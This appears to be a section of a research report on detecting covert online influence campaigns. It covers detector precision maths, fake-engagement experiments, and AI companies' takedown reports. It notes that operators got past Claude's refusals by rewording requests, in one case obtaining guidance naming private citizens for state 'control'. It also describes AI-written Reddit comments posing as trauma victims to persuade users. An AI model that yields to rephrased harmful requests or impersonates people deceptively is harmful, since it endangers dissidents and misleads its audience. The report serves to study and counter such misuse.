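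These estimates depend heavily on method. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing for investors, Meta estimated that less than 5% of daily users across its apps in late 2025 had only "violating" accounts, such as bots and spam accounts. A year earlier, its estimate was less than 3%. Meta attributes the increase to a change in method, and both figures rely on staff judgements about a limited sample. Meta (2026) reported 3.6 billion daily users in June, so two percentage points are about 72 million users, or 720 times the number of campaign accounts in the hypothetical.

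Far fewer accounts belong to removed campaigns. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted on 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, but the six coordinated networks in its latest threat report had only about 1,450 Facebook accounts between them. Facebook has more than 3 billion users, according to *Meta still has widest social media reach* (Hutchinson, 2026), so the networks had fewer than one account for every 2 million users. At that base rate, the hypothetical detector would be right about once in 23,000 flags.

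The 1,450 accounts are only the ones Meta caught, but a true rate of one in 5,000 on Facebook would require about 600,000 campaign accounts, over 400 times as many. On X, Two Six Technologies counted 5,000 to 11,000 covert accounts for each of Russia and China. If X had 500 million accounts, the two countries' covert accounts together would make up between one in 50,000 and one in 23,000. These counts also miss some accounts, but they suggest that one in 5,000 is more likely too high than too low.

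Broader definitions give much larger numbers. In a letter to the same committee, X's head of global government affairs reported 282.6 million suspensions for "multiple accounts and coordination" in the year to September 2025 (Fernández (2026), in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*). That category probably includes a lot of commercial spam, so the figure is not a useful estimate of how many accounts belong to political campaigns.

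Searching where campaigns are more common can improve precision. Suppose 50,000 of the hypothetical campaign accounts are among 5 million accounts discussing an election. The base rate there is 1%, and the same detector would have a precision of 48%. But this search would miss the 50,000 campaign accounts elsewhere, and somebody would have to guess which topic the campaigns had chosen.

### Adding a second check

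Another remedy is to run a second detector on the accounts the first one flagged. Suppose it has a recall of 80%, a false-positive rate of 1% and errors independent of the first detector's. It would flag 72,000 of the 90,000 campaign accounts and about 50,000 of the 5 million innocent ones. Precision would rise from 1.8% to 59%, while overall recall would fall to 72%. A third independent detector with the same error rates would raise precision to 99% and lower recall to 58%.

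Independence between detectors is hard to achieve because they often misclassify the same accounts. Botometer seems to have misclassified accounts because they were inactive, and a second program that relied on posting habits could do the same.

The next table shows the results if the second check still flags 1% of all innocent accounts, but a larger share of the innocent accounts that the first detector flagged.

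| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second check also flags | Innocent accounts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 50,000 | 59% |
| 5% | 250,000 | 22% |
| 20% | 1 million | 7% |
| 100% | 5 million | 1.4% |

In the last row, the second check lowers precision because it removes real targets and no false alarms. A platform that tested the second check on a random sample of innocent accounts would measure a false-positive rate of 1% in every row. To find out which row applied, it would have to test the check on accounts that the first detector had wrongly flagged. Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence, such as post content and payment records.

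### Scoring groups instead of accounts

Campaign accounts work together, so a monitor can combine weak evidence from several of them. Suppose software sorts all 500 million accounts into groups of 20 by similarity, and the 100,000 campaign accounts fill 5,000 of these groups. The monitor flags any group in which the original detector flags at least five accounts.

Nearly every campaign group would qualify. The detector flags an average of 0.2 accounts in an innocent group, so if errors were independent, only about one innocent group in 730,000 would qualify. That would mean 34 false alarms among 25 million groups, for a precision of 99%.

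But errors within a group are unlikely to be independent. The software groups similar accounts, so whatever makes one fan account or news aggregator look suspicious will often apply to the rest of its group. If one innocent group in 1,000 were flagged for this reason, there would be about 25,000 false alarms and precision would be 17%.

A precision of 17% is still about nine times that of scoring accounts one at a time. But the calculation assumes that the software found every campaign group. If it put two campaign accounts in a group with 18 innocent ones, the detector would flag about two accounts on average, and the group would usually go undetected.

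### What human review would cost

People can check flagged accounts before a platform acts on them. We can estimate the workload by assuming that an analyst needs five minutes to check an account or an hour to check a group of 20, and works 1,600 hours a year.

| What analysts review | Number of reviews | Share that are real targets | Analyst-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from one detector | 5.1 million accounts | 1.8% | 265 |
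| Flags from two independent checks | 122,000 accounts | 59% | 6 |
| Flags from two checks that share 20% of false alarms | 1.1 million accounts | 7% | 56 |
| Flagged groups, independent errors | 5,034 groups | 99% | 3 |
| Flagged groups, including lookalikes | 30,000 groups | 17% | 19 |

These costs are for one scan of the platform and would probably be higher in practice, since five minutes is not long to investigate a well-disguised account. A large company could still afford most of the options in the table, and 19 analysts reviewing groups is a small team for a platform of this size.

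The number of campaign accounts a smaller team finds depends on which flagged accounts it reviews first. Ten analysts could check 192,000 accounts a year. If they chose at random from the accounts flagged by the first detector, they would find about 3,400 campaign accounts. If they started with the highest-scoring accounts, and campaign accounts were ten times as common there, they would find about 34,000. In either case, the team's size limits the number found much more than the detector's 90% recall does.

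Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirmed 90% of the campaign accounts among the first detector's 5.1 million flags but also wrongly confirmed 5% of the innocent accounts, their final list would contain 81,000 campaign accounts and 250,000 innocent ones, a precision of 24%.

Reviewers may also become less careful when most alarms are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in network security, but research on power stations, mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false. An analyst who has just cleared 56 accounts in a row might not look closely at the next one.

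### Matching the action to the precision

Some actions are acceptable at a much lower precision than a ban requires. According to Fernández, X sets its thresholds partly by how serious a violation is and how easily it can reverse the action. High scores usually trigger automatic action, while lower ones go to human reviewers. Besides suspending accounts, X can show them an anti-spam challenge, reduce their reach or temporarily remove some features.

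An action does more good than harm if precision is higher than harm ÷ (harm + benefit), where harm is the damage done by applying it to an innocent account and benefit is the value of applying it to a campaign account. If banning a campaign account does 1 point of good and banning an innocent person does 20 points of harm, the platform should ban accounts only if precision is above about 95%.

If asking an innocent user to verify their account counts as 0.01 points of harm and the request stops every campaign account that receives it, the minimum is about 1%. The original detector, at 1.8%, would meet it. If half of the campaign accounts could pass the check, that would halve the benefit and raise the minimum to about 2%, slightly more than the detector achieves. Operators who can buy phone numbers or verified accounts would probably pass often.

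A verification request also provides new evidence. If 70% of flagged campaign accounts and 2% of flagged innocent accounts failed it, 39% of the accounts that failed would be campaign accounts. Many of the innocent accounts that failed would probably be inactive ones whose owners never saw the request, which is a reason to suspend such accounts temporarily instead of deleting them.

Ranking an account's posts lower in people's feeds is a milder penalty than a ban, but the account's owner may not notice it and so may never appeal. The platform would then learn less about its mistakes. A small harm to each person can also add up when 5 million innocent people are penalized.

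### Estimating how many campaign accounts exist

As with machine-written text, a platform might be able to estimate the total number of targets even if it can't tell which flags are right. The share of accounts that get a flag is recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

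In the example, the detector flags 1.0178% of accounts, so the estimate is (0.010178 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.02%. This is exactly right only because the calculation used the true error rates.

Suppose instead that the true false-positive rate is 1.1% while the platform still believes it is 1.0%. The detector would flag 1.1178% of accounts, and the formula would estimate that 0.132% of accounts, or about 662,000, belong to the campaign, which is more than six times too high. If the true false-positive rate were 0.9%, the estimate would be about minus 462,000 accounts.

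Ordinary testing can't measure the false-positive rate precisely enough to prevent this. A test on 10,000 innocent accounts would leave an uncertainty of about 0.2 percentage points, ten times the base rate the platform is trying to estimate. To get within 20% of the true number of campaign accounts, the platform would need to test about 30 million known innocent accounts, and the false-positive rate would have to stay the same afterwards. That rate might change. Meta reports that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025.

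A better method is to review a random sample of the flagged accounts. Reviewing 5,000 would take roughly 420 hours, and accurate reviewers would expect to find about 88 campaign accounts. They could then estimate that the detector had caught 90,000 campaign accounts, give or take about 20%. To estimate the total, including accounts the detector missed, they would still need to know its recall, which is uncertain for campaigns unlike those already found.

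The accuracy of this method depends on the accuracy of the reviewers instead of the false-positive rate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the innocent accounts in the sample, they would count about 49 extra campaign accounts and overestimate the total by more than half. Meta has seen a similar effect in its estimates. The measured share of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which the company attributes to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

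## What platforms and AI companies catch in practice

An outsider can measure how much fake activity a platform removes by buying some and checking how much of it gets taken down. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has done this since 2019. The buyers know which likes and comments they paid for, so they can measure recall on live platforms without knowing how common fake accounts are.

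### Buying fake engagement on seven platforms

In the latest round, from September to November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 non-political posts from 28 accounts they had set up. They paid commercial providers €252 for likes, comments, shares, views and followers, and traced this engagement to 30,011 fake accounts. Five weeks after the purchase, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024.

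That average gives each platform the same weight regardless of how many fake accounts it hosted, so the share of all 30,011 accounts that disappeared could be quite different. Leaving out Bluesky, which was new to the test, lowers the average only to 49.7%, while leaving out the Russian network VKontakte lowers it to 43%.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
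|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |

TikTok has two figures in the last column because the centre's publication gives 68% in a table and 83% in the text. The average across platforms is 72% with the first figure and 74% with the second, so most of the purchased engagement survived either way. The publication's summary also states that X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions, which matches the engagement figure but not the 82% given for accounts.

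A platform can remove an account but leave its activity in place. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts, but about 70% of the engagement still counted towards the posts' totals. A customer who wants a post to look popular cares more about those totals than about whether the accounts still exist.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat a high account price partly as a sign that a platform makes fake accounts hard to create. VKontakte fits this pattern, but X doesn't. X removed 82% of the test accounts, yet new ones still cost about a cent. Removals raise the effective price. If accounts for sale disappeared at the same rate as the test accounts, one that lasted five weeks would cost about €18 on VKontakte, 7 cents on X and 1 cent on Instagram.

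Reporting fake accounts achieved little. The team reported a sample after five weeks, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts. VKontakte removed 2% and X 2.5%. Those two platforms' software had presumably already missed the accounts that were left to report, which may partly explain the low rates. TikTok removed the fake engagement from a sample of posts the team sent it, but left similar engagement on posts the team had not sent.

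The team also tested whether software could run the accounts. A spreadsheet held a description of each post, GPT-4o wrote the text, an image service drew the same invented character each time, and commercial scheduling software published the posts. This worked on all seven platforms, with no human involvement after setup. For €10, the team could have generated thousands of images or hundreds of videos.

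Registering accounts automatically was harder. Facebook and Bluesky immediately suspended accounts registered this way, and the team could not automate registration on VKontakte, but the other four platforms allowed it. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all four of the team's posting accounts and X had removed two of four, both citing inauthentic behaviour. The accounts had also received purchased engagement, so the removals are not evidence that either platform recognised the AI-written posts.

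Purchased engagement should be among the easiest fake activity to catch, because providers reuse the same accounts for many customers. These accounts also promoted cryptocurrency scams, followed Indian politicians and amplified praise for China's military, a combination of interests few real people have. An operation that ran its own accounts for a single purpose would not show such a mix.

The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms, so a platform could score well even if it deleted real people's accounts. This matters most for VKontakte, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say its results could be consistent with broader efforts to strengthen digital control.

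A harder case comes from the Israeli company Cyabra, which analysed 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. Cyabra classed 22% of the profiles as fake. These accounts had local names and AI-generated pictures, and wrote comments that fitted the conversation. But nobody had bought these accounts for a test, so they weren't known in advance to be fake, and the 22% figure depends on Cyabra's methods being right.

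### X's bot farm

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm. According to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), roughly 200 of them had tried to turn Americans against AI data centres, for example by posting that the centres strain the electricity grid and raise bills. Crowdfund Insider's *China Bots Identified as Fomenting Dissent in the US on X* reports that X suspended the accounts. The researcher Renée DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years (*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*).

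The data centre posts made the headlines, but they came from only 0.1% of the farm's 200,000 accounts. The whole farm would be 18 to 40 times the number of covert pro-Chinese accounts that Two Six Technologies counted on X. Many of the farm's accounts may have been idle or posting spam, which the contractor's method would leave out, or outside monitors may be missing most of the network.

The answer affects estimates of how rare campaign accounts are. If X had 500 million accounts, this farm alone would make up one in 2,500 of them, a much larger share than Two Six Technologies' counts suggest. If only the 200 accounts took part in a political campaign, their share would be one in 2.5 million.

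Two months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had described a similar campaign, in which a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, generated comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted them. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments* reports that the bots X found had probably used ChatGPT for their images. X and OpenAI may have found parts of the same operation, but a shared theme and the use of a popular image generator don't prove it.

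OpenAI had evidence that readers of the posts could not see. The users prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese to write comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They also had it edit their work reports. One report explained how to run Facebook accounts that portrayed convincing daily lives, keep backup accounts, and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

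### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the operations they find on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published at the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own communities, or spreads to new communities on one platform.
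3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outlets pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The scale measures how far content travelled, not whether anyone believed it. An operation can reach Category Five because one politician repeated its claim, even if everyone who heard the politician already agreed.

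### How Anthropic found nine operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The company disrupted them between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio and online content in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | 4 |
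| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Continuing investigations in the region | 2 |
| Election manipulation platform for Malaysia | Internal detection | 2 |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Internal detection | None given |
| Campaign plans for Iranian state propaganda bodies | Internal investigation | 3 |
| Fake news for rural audiences in Bangladesh | Internal investigation | 3 |
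| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Internal investigation | 2 |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | Internal investigation | 3 |

Anthropic credits its internal detections in only two of the nine cases. The internal investigations may have started with an automated alert, so software could have played a larger part than is apparent from the table. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, so the proportions may not hold for all the operations it finds.

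Anthropic learned of the operation with the highest rating from an outside tip. Its operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write pro-Russian scripts for a radio station that broadcasts daily, and local news outlets carried some of the content. A detector that scans social media posts would have missed the broadcasts. The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project whose investigators had been following the Russian organisation behind the station.

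In the French case, Anthropic traced a large automated operation to a digital advertising agency but could not identify the agency's customers. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, roughly 127 per site, and had about 320 linked accounts on X. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

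On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, a publicly visible sign of coordination. Anthropic could also see a repeated prompt that required the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. Investigators could connect all 70 sites to one operator because they shared a hosting setup.

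Anthropic says it stopped this operation before it could build a real audience, and most of the articles it identified drew little engagement. But it disrupted the operation in December 2025 at the earliest, several months after the sites went up. The network had published thousands of articles before the ban, so it may have failed to find readers more because of its content than because Anthropic acted quickly.

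In Malaysia, the operator used Claude to build a campaign's software, not just to write its posts. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The platform combined census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. New accounts went through a "warm-up" period of ordinary activity before the operator used them. A control panel set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.

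Claude refused some of this work, for example after it recognised one document as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. A refusal can slow operators down, but they also learn from it which words to avoid.

The categories are not fully comparable between cases. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on channels on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience outside those accounts. This would normally be Category Two under Nimmo's definitions. OpenAI's Category Three ratings refer to signs that content reached authentic audiences.

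### OpenAI's reports from June, August and October 2026

Both Chinese campaigns in OpenAI's June report were in Category One. The second campaign criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and one of its operators called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood platforms with comments. OpenAI connected these accounts to others on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked. ChatGPT had not written the posts about the leak, so OpenAI had to find the connection by looking at which accounts publicly reposted each other.

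In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the fake research institute mentioned earlier, the International Burke Institute. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts that promoted the institute, but most of the operation did not use ChatGPT. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some with the wrong author listed. For example, an article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

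A detector of machine-written text would probably not have flagged most of these articles, because people had written them. A search for copied text would have worked much better. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The operation's posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI's October report contained its most serious cases so far. The company rated a Russian operation in Latin America Category Five and an Iranian operation Category Four. Few of its earlier cases had risen above Category One or Two, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

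The Russian operation secretly controlled a research centre whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The employees produced much of the centre's published material themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one report, they claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as an enemy. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

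Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Internal reports are therefore good evidence of who was involved but poor evidence of success, because the writers wanted to impress their superiors.

The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and offered editors articles under their names. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles, including one outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few reactions and which OpenAI rated only Category Two. A monitor that looked for fake accounts might have caught the comments but missed the articles.

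### What AI companies can't see

When an operator runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the model's developer cannot read the prompts and has no account to ban. The operator can also train the model further so that it stops refusing requests. OpenAI writes that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises open-weight models run locally.

The two Chinese campaigns in the June report used ChatGPT anyway, and OpenAI could not tell why, though convenience or quality may explain it. As open-weight models improve, operators have less reason to accept the risk of using a hosted model, so AI companies could report fewer cases even if the number of campaigns rises.

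Operators who do use hosted models can split their work across accounts and companies. The one in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and had Claude write image descriptions that probably went to another company's model. The Kenyan case came to light because OpenAI noticed a previously banned operator back on its service and passed on a tip. Sharing information this way helps with operators who move between large companies, but not once they run models on their own machines.

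Many prompts also look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The Kenyan operator used the same template, a request for batches of exactly 50 posts, for both political work and shop advertisements, so a detector could not have distinguished the two from the template alone.

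Still, one careless use of a hosted model can expose an operation that otherwise avoids such models. The operators of the fake institute needed ChatGPT for only a small part of their work, and the Russian operators in Latin America used it mostly for paperwork. Both groups would have been harder to find if they had written everything themselves or used a local model.

### The Reddit experiment

The best-known case of AI persuasion that its audience failed to notice ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the original poster's age, gender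 and politics from their posting history.

The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments, but its moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. The moderators informed the forum's members in April 2025, and after widespread criticism the researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit had removed some of the accounts by then, so its systems had caught part of the activity. Others stayed active and apparently passed as human.

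Most of the detectors described so far would have found few signals in these accounts. Together, the accounts posted about 14 comments a day, on subjects other people had chosen. They had no common story to promote and no reason to share links or repost each other's comments. The researchers also said that a person checked each comment before it went up.

Users of the forum award a point, called a delta, to a comment that changes their view. A draft of the paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The human commenters were not a randomised comparison group. People on this forum have also asked to be persuaded, so the effect would probably be smaller elsewhere. But the users judged for themselves whether their views had changed, without knowing they were in an experiment, which is rare in research on AI persuasion.

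### Does what slips through matter?

The best evidence that undetected campaigns may not matter much is the study mentioned earlier that found no effect from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which ran largely unnoticed. Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Americans before the election and linked their answers to the accounts they followed. The people who saw the most Russian posts were mainly strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. Respondents also saw far more posts from ordinary news media and American politicians than from the Russian accounts.

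But the study covers one platform and one rather crude operation, and a survey of this size could miss a small effect or one confined to a few people. The study also concerns posts that people scrolled past, whereas the accounts on r/changemyview replied to individuals with arguments written for them. Those replies are closer to the conversations in which Hackenburg and colleagues measured shifts of 8 points or more. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI don't measure effects on opinion.

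The reports suggest that campaigns carried by media outlets deserve the most attention. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content. If this pattern holds, an editor who checks that a contributor is a real person could prevent more exposure than a platform that deletes thousands of accounts nobody reads.

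But these patterns come only from operations that investigators caught, and the missed ones may be different. Suppose there are 100 operations, of which 80 reach few people and 20 reach many. If investigators catch half of the small ones and a quarter of the large ones, 11% of the operations they catch will be large, compared with 27% of those they miss. If they instead catch a quarter of the small ones and half of the large ones, the figures are 33% and 14%. The published cases could therefore lead readers to underestimate or overestimate the importance of the undetected ones.

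It is hard to say which is closer to the truth. A campaign that reaches many people attracts journalists and fact-checkers, which makes it easier to find. But the two most successful operations in OpenAI's reports relied on real employees and real editors, whom most detectors would classify as genuine. Early bans make the question harder to answer, because a campaign stopped in its first month might have grown.

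Comparing the lists of two independent investigators could give a rough estimate of the total number of operations, including those both missed. Suppose one finds 30 operations, another finds 20, and six are on both lists. The first investigator found six of the second's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all operations, there are about 100. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. But AI companies exchange tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If sharing raised the overlap from six to 12, the estimate would fall from 100 to 50. An operation that used only open-weight models would also have almost no chance of being on an AI company's list.

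### What outside researchers can check

Researchers could check more of these claims with the platforms' data, but X now charges for bulk data and forbids scraping. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X had published no enforcement figures for the period of their experiment, and that Meta reports removals of fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram. TikTok was the only platform that agreed to discuss their findings.

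DiResta argues that political attacks on this research in the United States have damaged people's ability to understand foreign influence. X's announcement is an example of the problem, because outsiders need to see the suspended accounts to work out whether all 200,000 belonged to one farm, who ran it and how many people saw its posts.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data. A national regulator decides whether applicants are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The platform can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets.

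Researchers could in principle use this second route to answer questions that they can't answer by buying likes. They could request records of suspended accounts, or the sign-up data that platforms use to link them, and test whether a platform's detectors miss particular kinds of operation. But the research must concern risks to the EU, so a study of Chinese posts about American electricity bills might not qualify unless the same network was also active in Europe.

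The European Commission has been slow to enforce platforms' duty to give researchers access to public data. In October 2025, it reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access, more than two years after the duty began to apply to X.

The law was written for platforms and search engines and gives researchers no general right to the prompts that AI companies hold. Anthropic published a sample of the French network's web addresses and matching X accounts, so outsiders can examine the sites, but they have to rely on the company's description of what the operator typed into Claude.

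## What monitoring costs in privacy and free expression

Giving investigators more data would help them find manipulation campaigns, but most of the accounts in that data belong to people who aren't involved in any. Some of these people will be wrongly accused. Others may post less because they expect to be watched, or end up in a government's files because of their opinions.

### Accusing real people of being bots

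Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that showed what more than 600 Twitter accounts on a secret list were posting about. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American group that studies foreign interference, hosted it from August 2017 to December 2018, and journalists often cited it as a record of what Russian bots were promoting. But a review for Twitter found that only 36 of 644 accounts on the list had registered in Russia, according to the Daily Dot. *Twitter Files* (Soave, 2023) quotes an internal email in which Twitter's head of trust and safety wrote that the dashboard "falsely accuses a bunch of legitimate right-leaning accounts of being Russian bots". Colleagues talked him out of saying so publicly.

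In a fact sheet responding to the criticism, the Alliance for Securing Democracy says it never claimed that all the accounts were bots. Software had picked the most influential accounts in networks that engaged with Russian state media and known influence operations. The team did not check every account, because it wanted to study the network as a whole. It warned in its published notes that some accounts belonged to real users and that many were outside Russia.

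The registration figure is a weak test, since Russian operators who pose as Americans have good reason to register outside Russia. But the alliance's method could not distinguish such an operator from an American who liked the same articles. The alliance kept the list secret to protect the people on it from harassment, so they could not find out they were on it or object. The alliance says it never shared the list in a way that could have got anyone banned. The dashboard probably harmed political groups more than individuals, because it gave people a reason to dismiss conservative hashtag campaigns as Russian. The alliance itself disputed one such claim, about a campaign supporting the Fox News host Laura Ingraham.

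Monitoring can harm privacy more when the account names are published. In 2018 the Brussels group EU DisinfoLab studied tweets about a French political scandal. Files published to back up the findings contained data on about 55,000 accounts and classified some of them by political leaning. In 2022 Belgium's data protection authority fined the group and one of its researchers a few thousand euros for breaking privacy law.

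False accusations also spread without any detector. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X then claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in communities supporting Donald Trump, Reform UK and the German party AfD. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. Graphika, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, checked the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* and found that none of these communities had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters.

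The most cited chart measured automated web traffic from Yandex's network, which comes mostly from its search engine's indexing program. Someone had put the Reform UK logo next to the chart, although it contained no data about the party. A Czech member of the European Parliament shared another, unsourced chart that showed activity around AfD falling by as much as 56%. Graphika counted 40,365 posts from AfD-related accounts on Sunday 11 October, 4% fewer than a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday count had risen or fallen by as much as 38%.

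These figures don't rule out Russian-run accounts in the communities, because an operator may not depend on Yandex. The episode shows how readily people treat a sudden change in one number as proof that their opponents are fake. Here monitoring data helped the accused, a benefit that people tend to overlook when they discuss the harms of monitoring.

### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

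A detector can have a low average error rate but a high one in a particular community. In the experiment with planted Telegram campaigns, false alarms were more common in some political groups than in others, and some detectors of machine-written text have flagged non-native writers far more often than native ones.

The consultancy BSR found a similar problem on a live service when it reviewed how Meta had handled posts about the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. A company that builds influence detectors for only some languages could create the same imbalance.

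A difference in how often groups get flagged is not enough to show bias. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that Twitter users who shared pro-Trump hashtags in 2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those who shared pro-Biden ones. The pro-Trump users also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. A neutral rule against sharing such links would therefore have led to more suspensions among pro-Trump users. To find bias, an auditor has to compare how often innocent members of each group get flagged, which requires knowing who is innocent.

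### Measuring chilled speech

Most measurements of self-censorship come from research on government surveillance. Jonathon Penney (2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks publicised the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and the longer-term trend turned downwards. Interest in terrorism changes with the news, so surveillance may not explain all of the decline. Marthews and Tucker found that after the leaks people also made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

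Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) tested willingness to speak by showing about 250 Americans a fictional Facebook post about US air strikes, reminding some of them first that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made people less willing to express an opinion they thought was unpopular, but mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. The sample was small, and participants reported only what they would do.

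In October 2025 three American unions sued the US government over its use of AI to screen noncitizens' social media posts. According to their complaint, more than 60% of surveyed United Auto Workers members who knew about the screening had changed what they did online. The true share could be much lower, because members who had changed their behaviour may have been more likely to answer, and the unions needed evidence of harm for their case.

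None of this research measures the effect of a platform looking for covert campaigns. The effect is probably smaller if the worst outcome is a lost account than if it is deportation. It could still be large for people who rely on pseudonyms, since a search for fake accounts threatens them even if they haven't deceived anyone.

### When states turn the tools on dissent

Software that finds influence operations collects posts, scores them and looks for connections between accounts. Governments can use the same methods to find critics. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes several operations that used Claude for this kind of work.

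| Step | Use against influence operations | Use that Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Score content | Look for propaganda | A probable Chinese government contractor scored posts and news articles by political sensitivity |
| Analyse networks | Find accounts that act together | An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts |
| Profile account owners | Work out who is behind a campaign | A commercial vendor sorted people by location, demographic group and political leaning |
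| Report to analysts | Warn of a new campaign | A Chinese police unit produced daily reports on politically sensitive incidents |

In one Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. The user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control", including people who might file official complaints. A local state security bureau asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It also wrote a manual so its staff could repeat the work.

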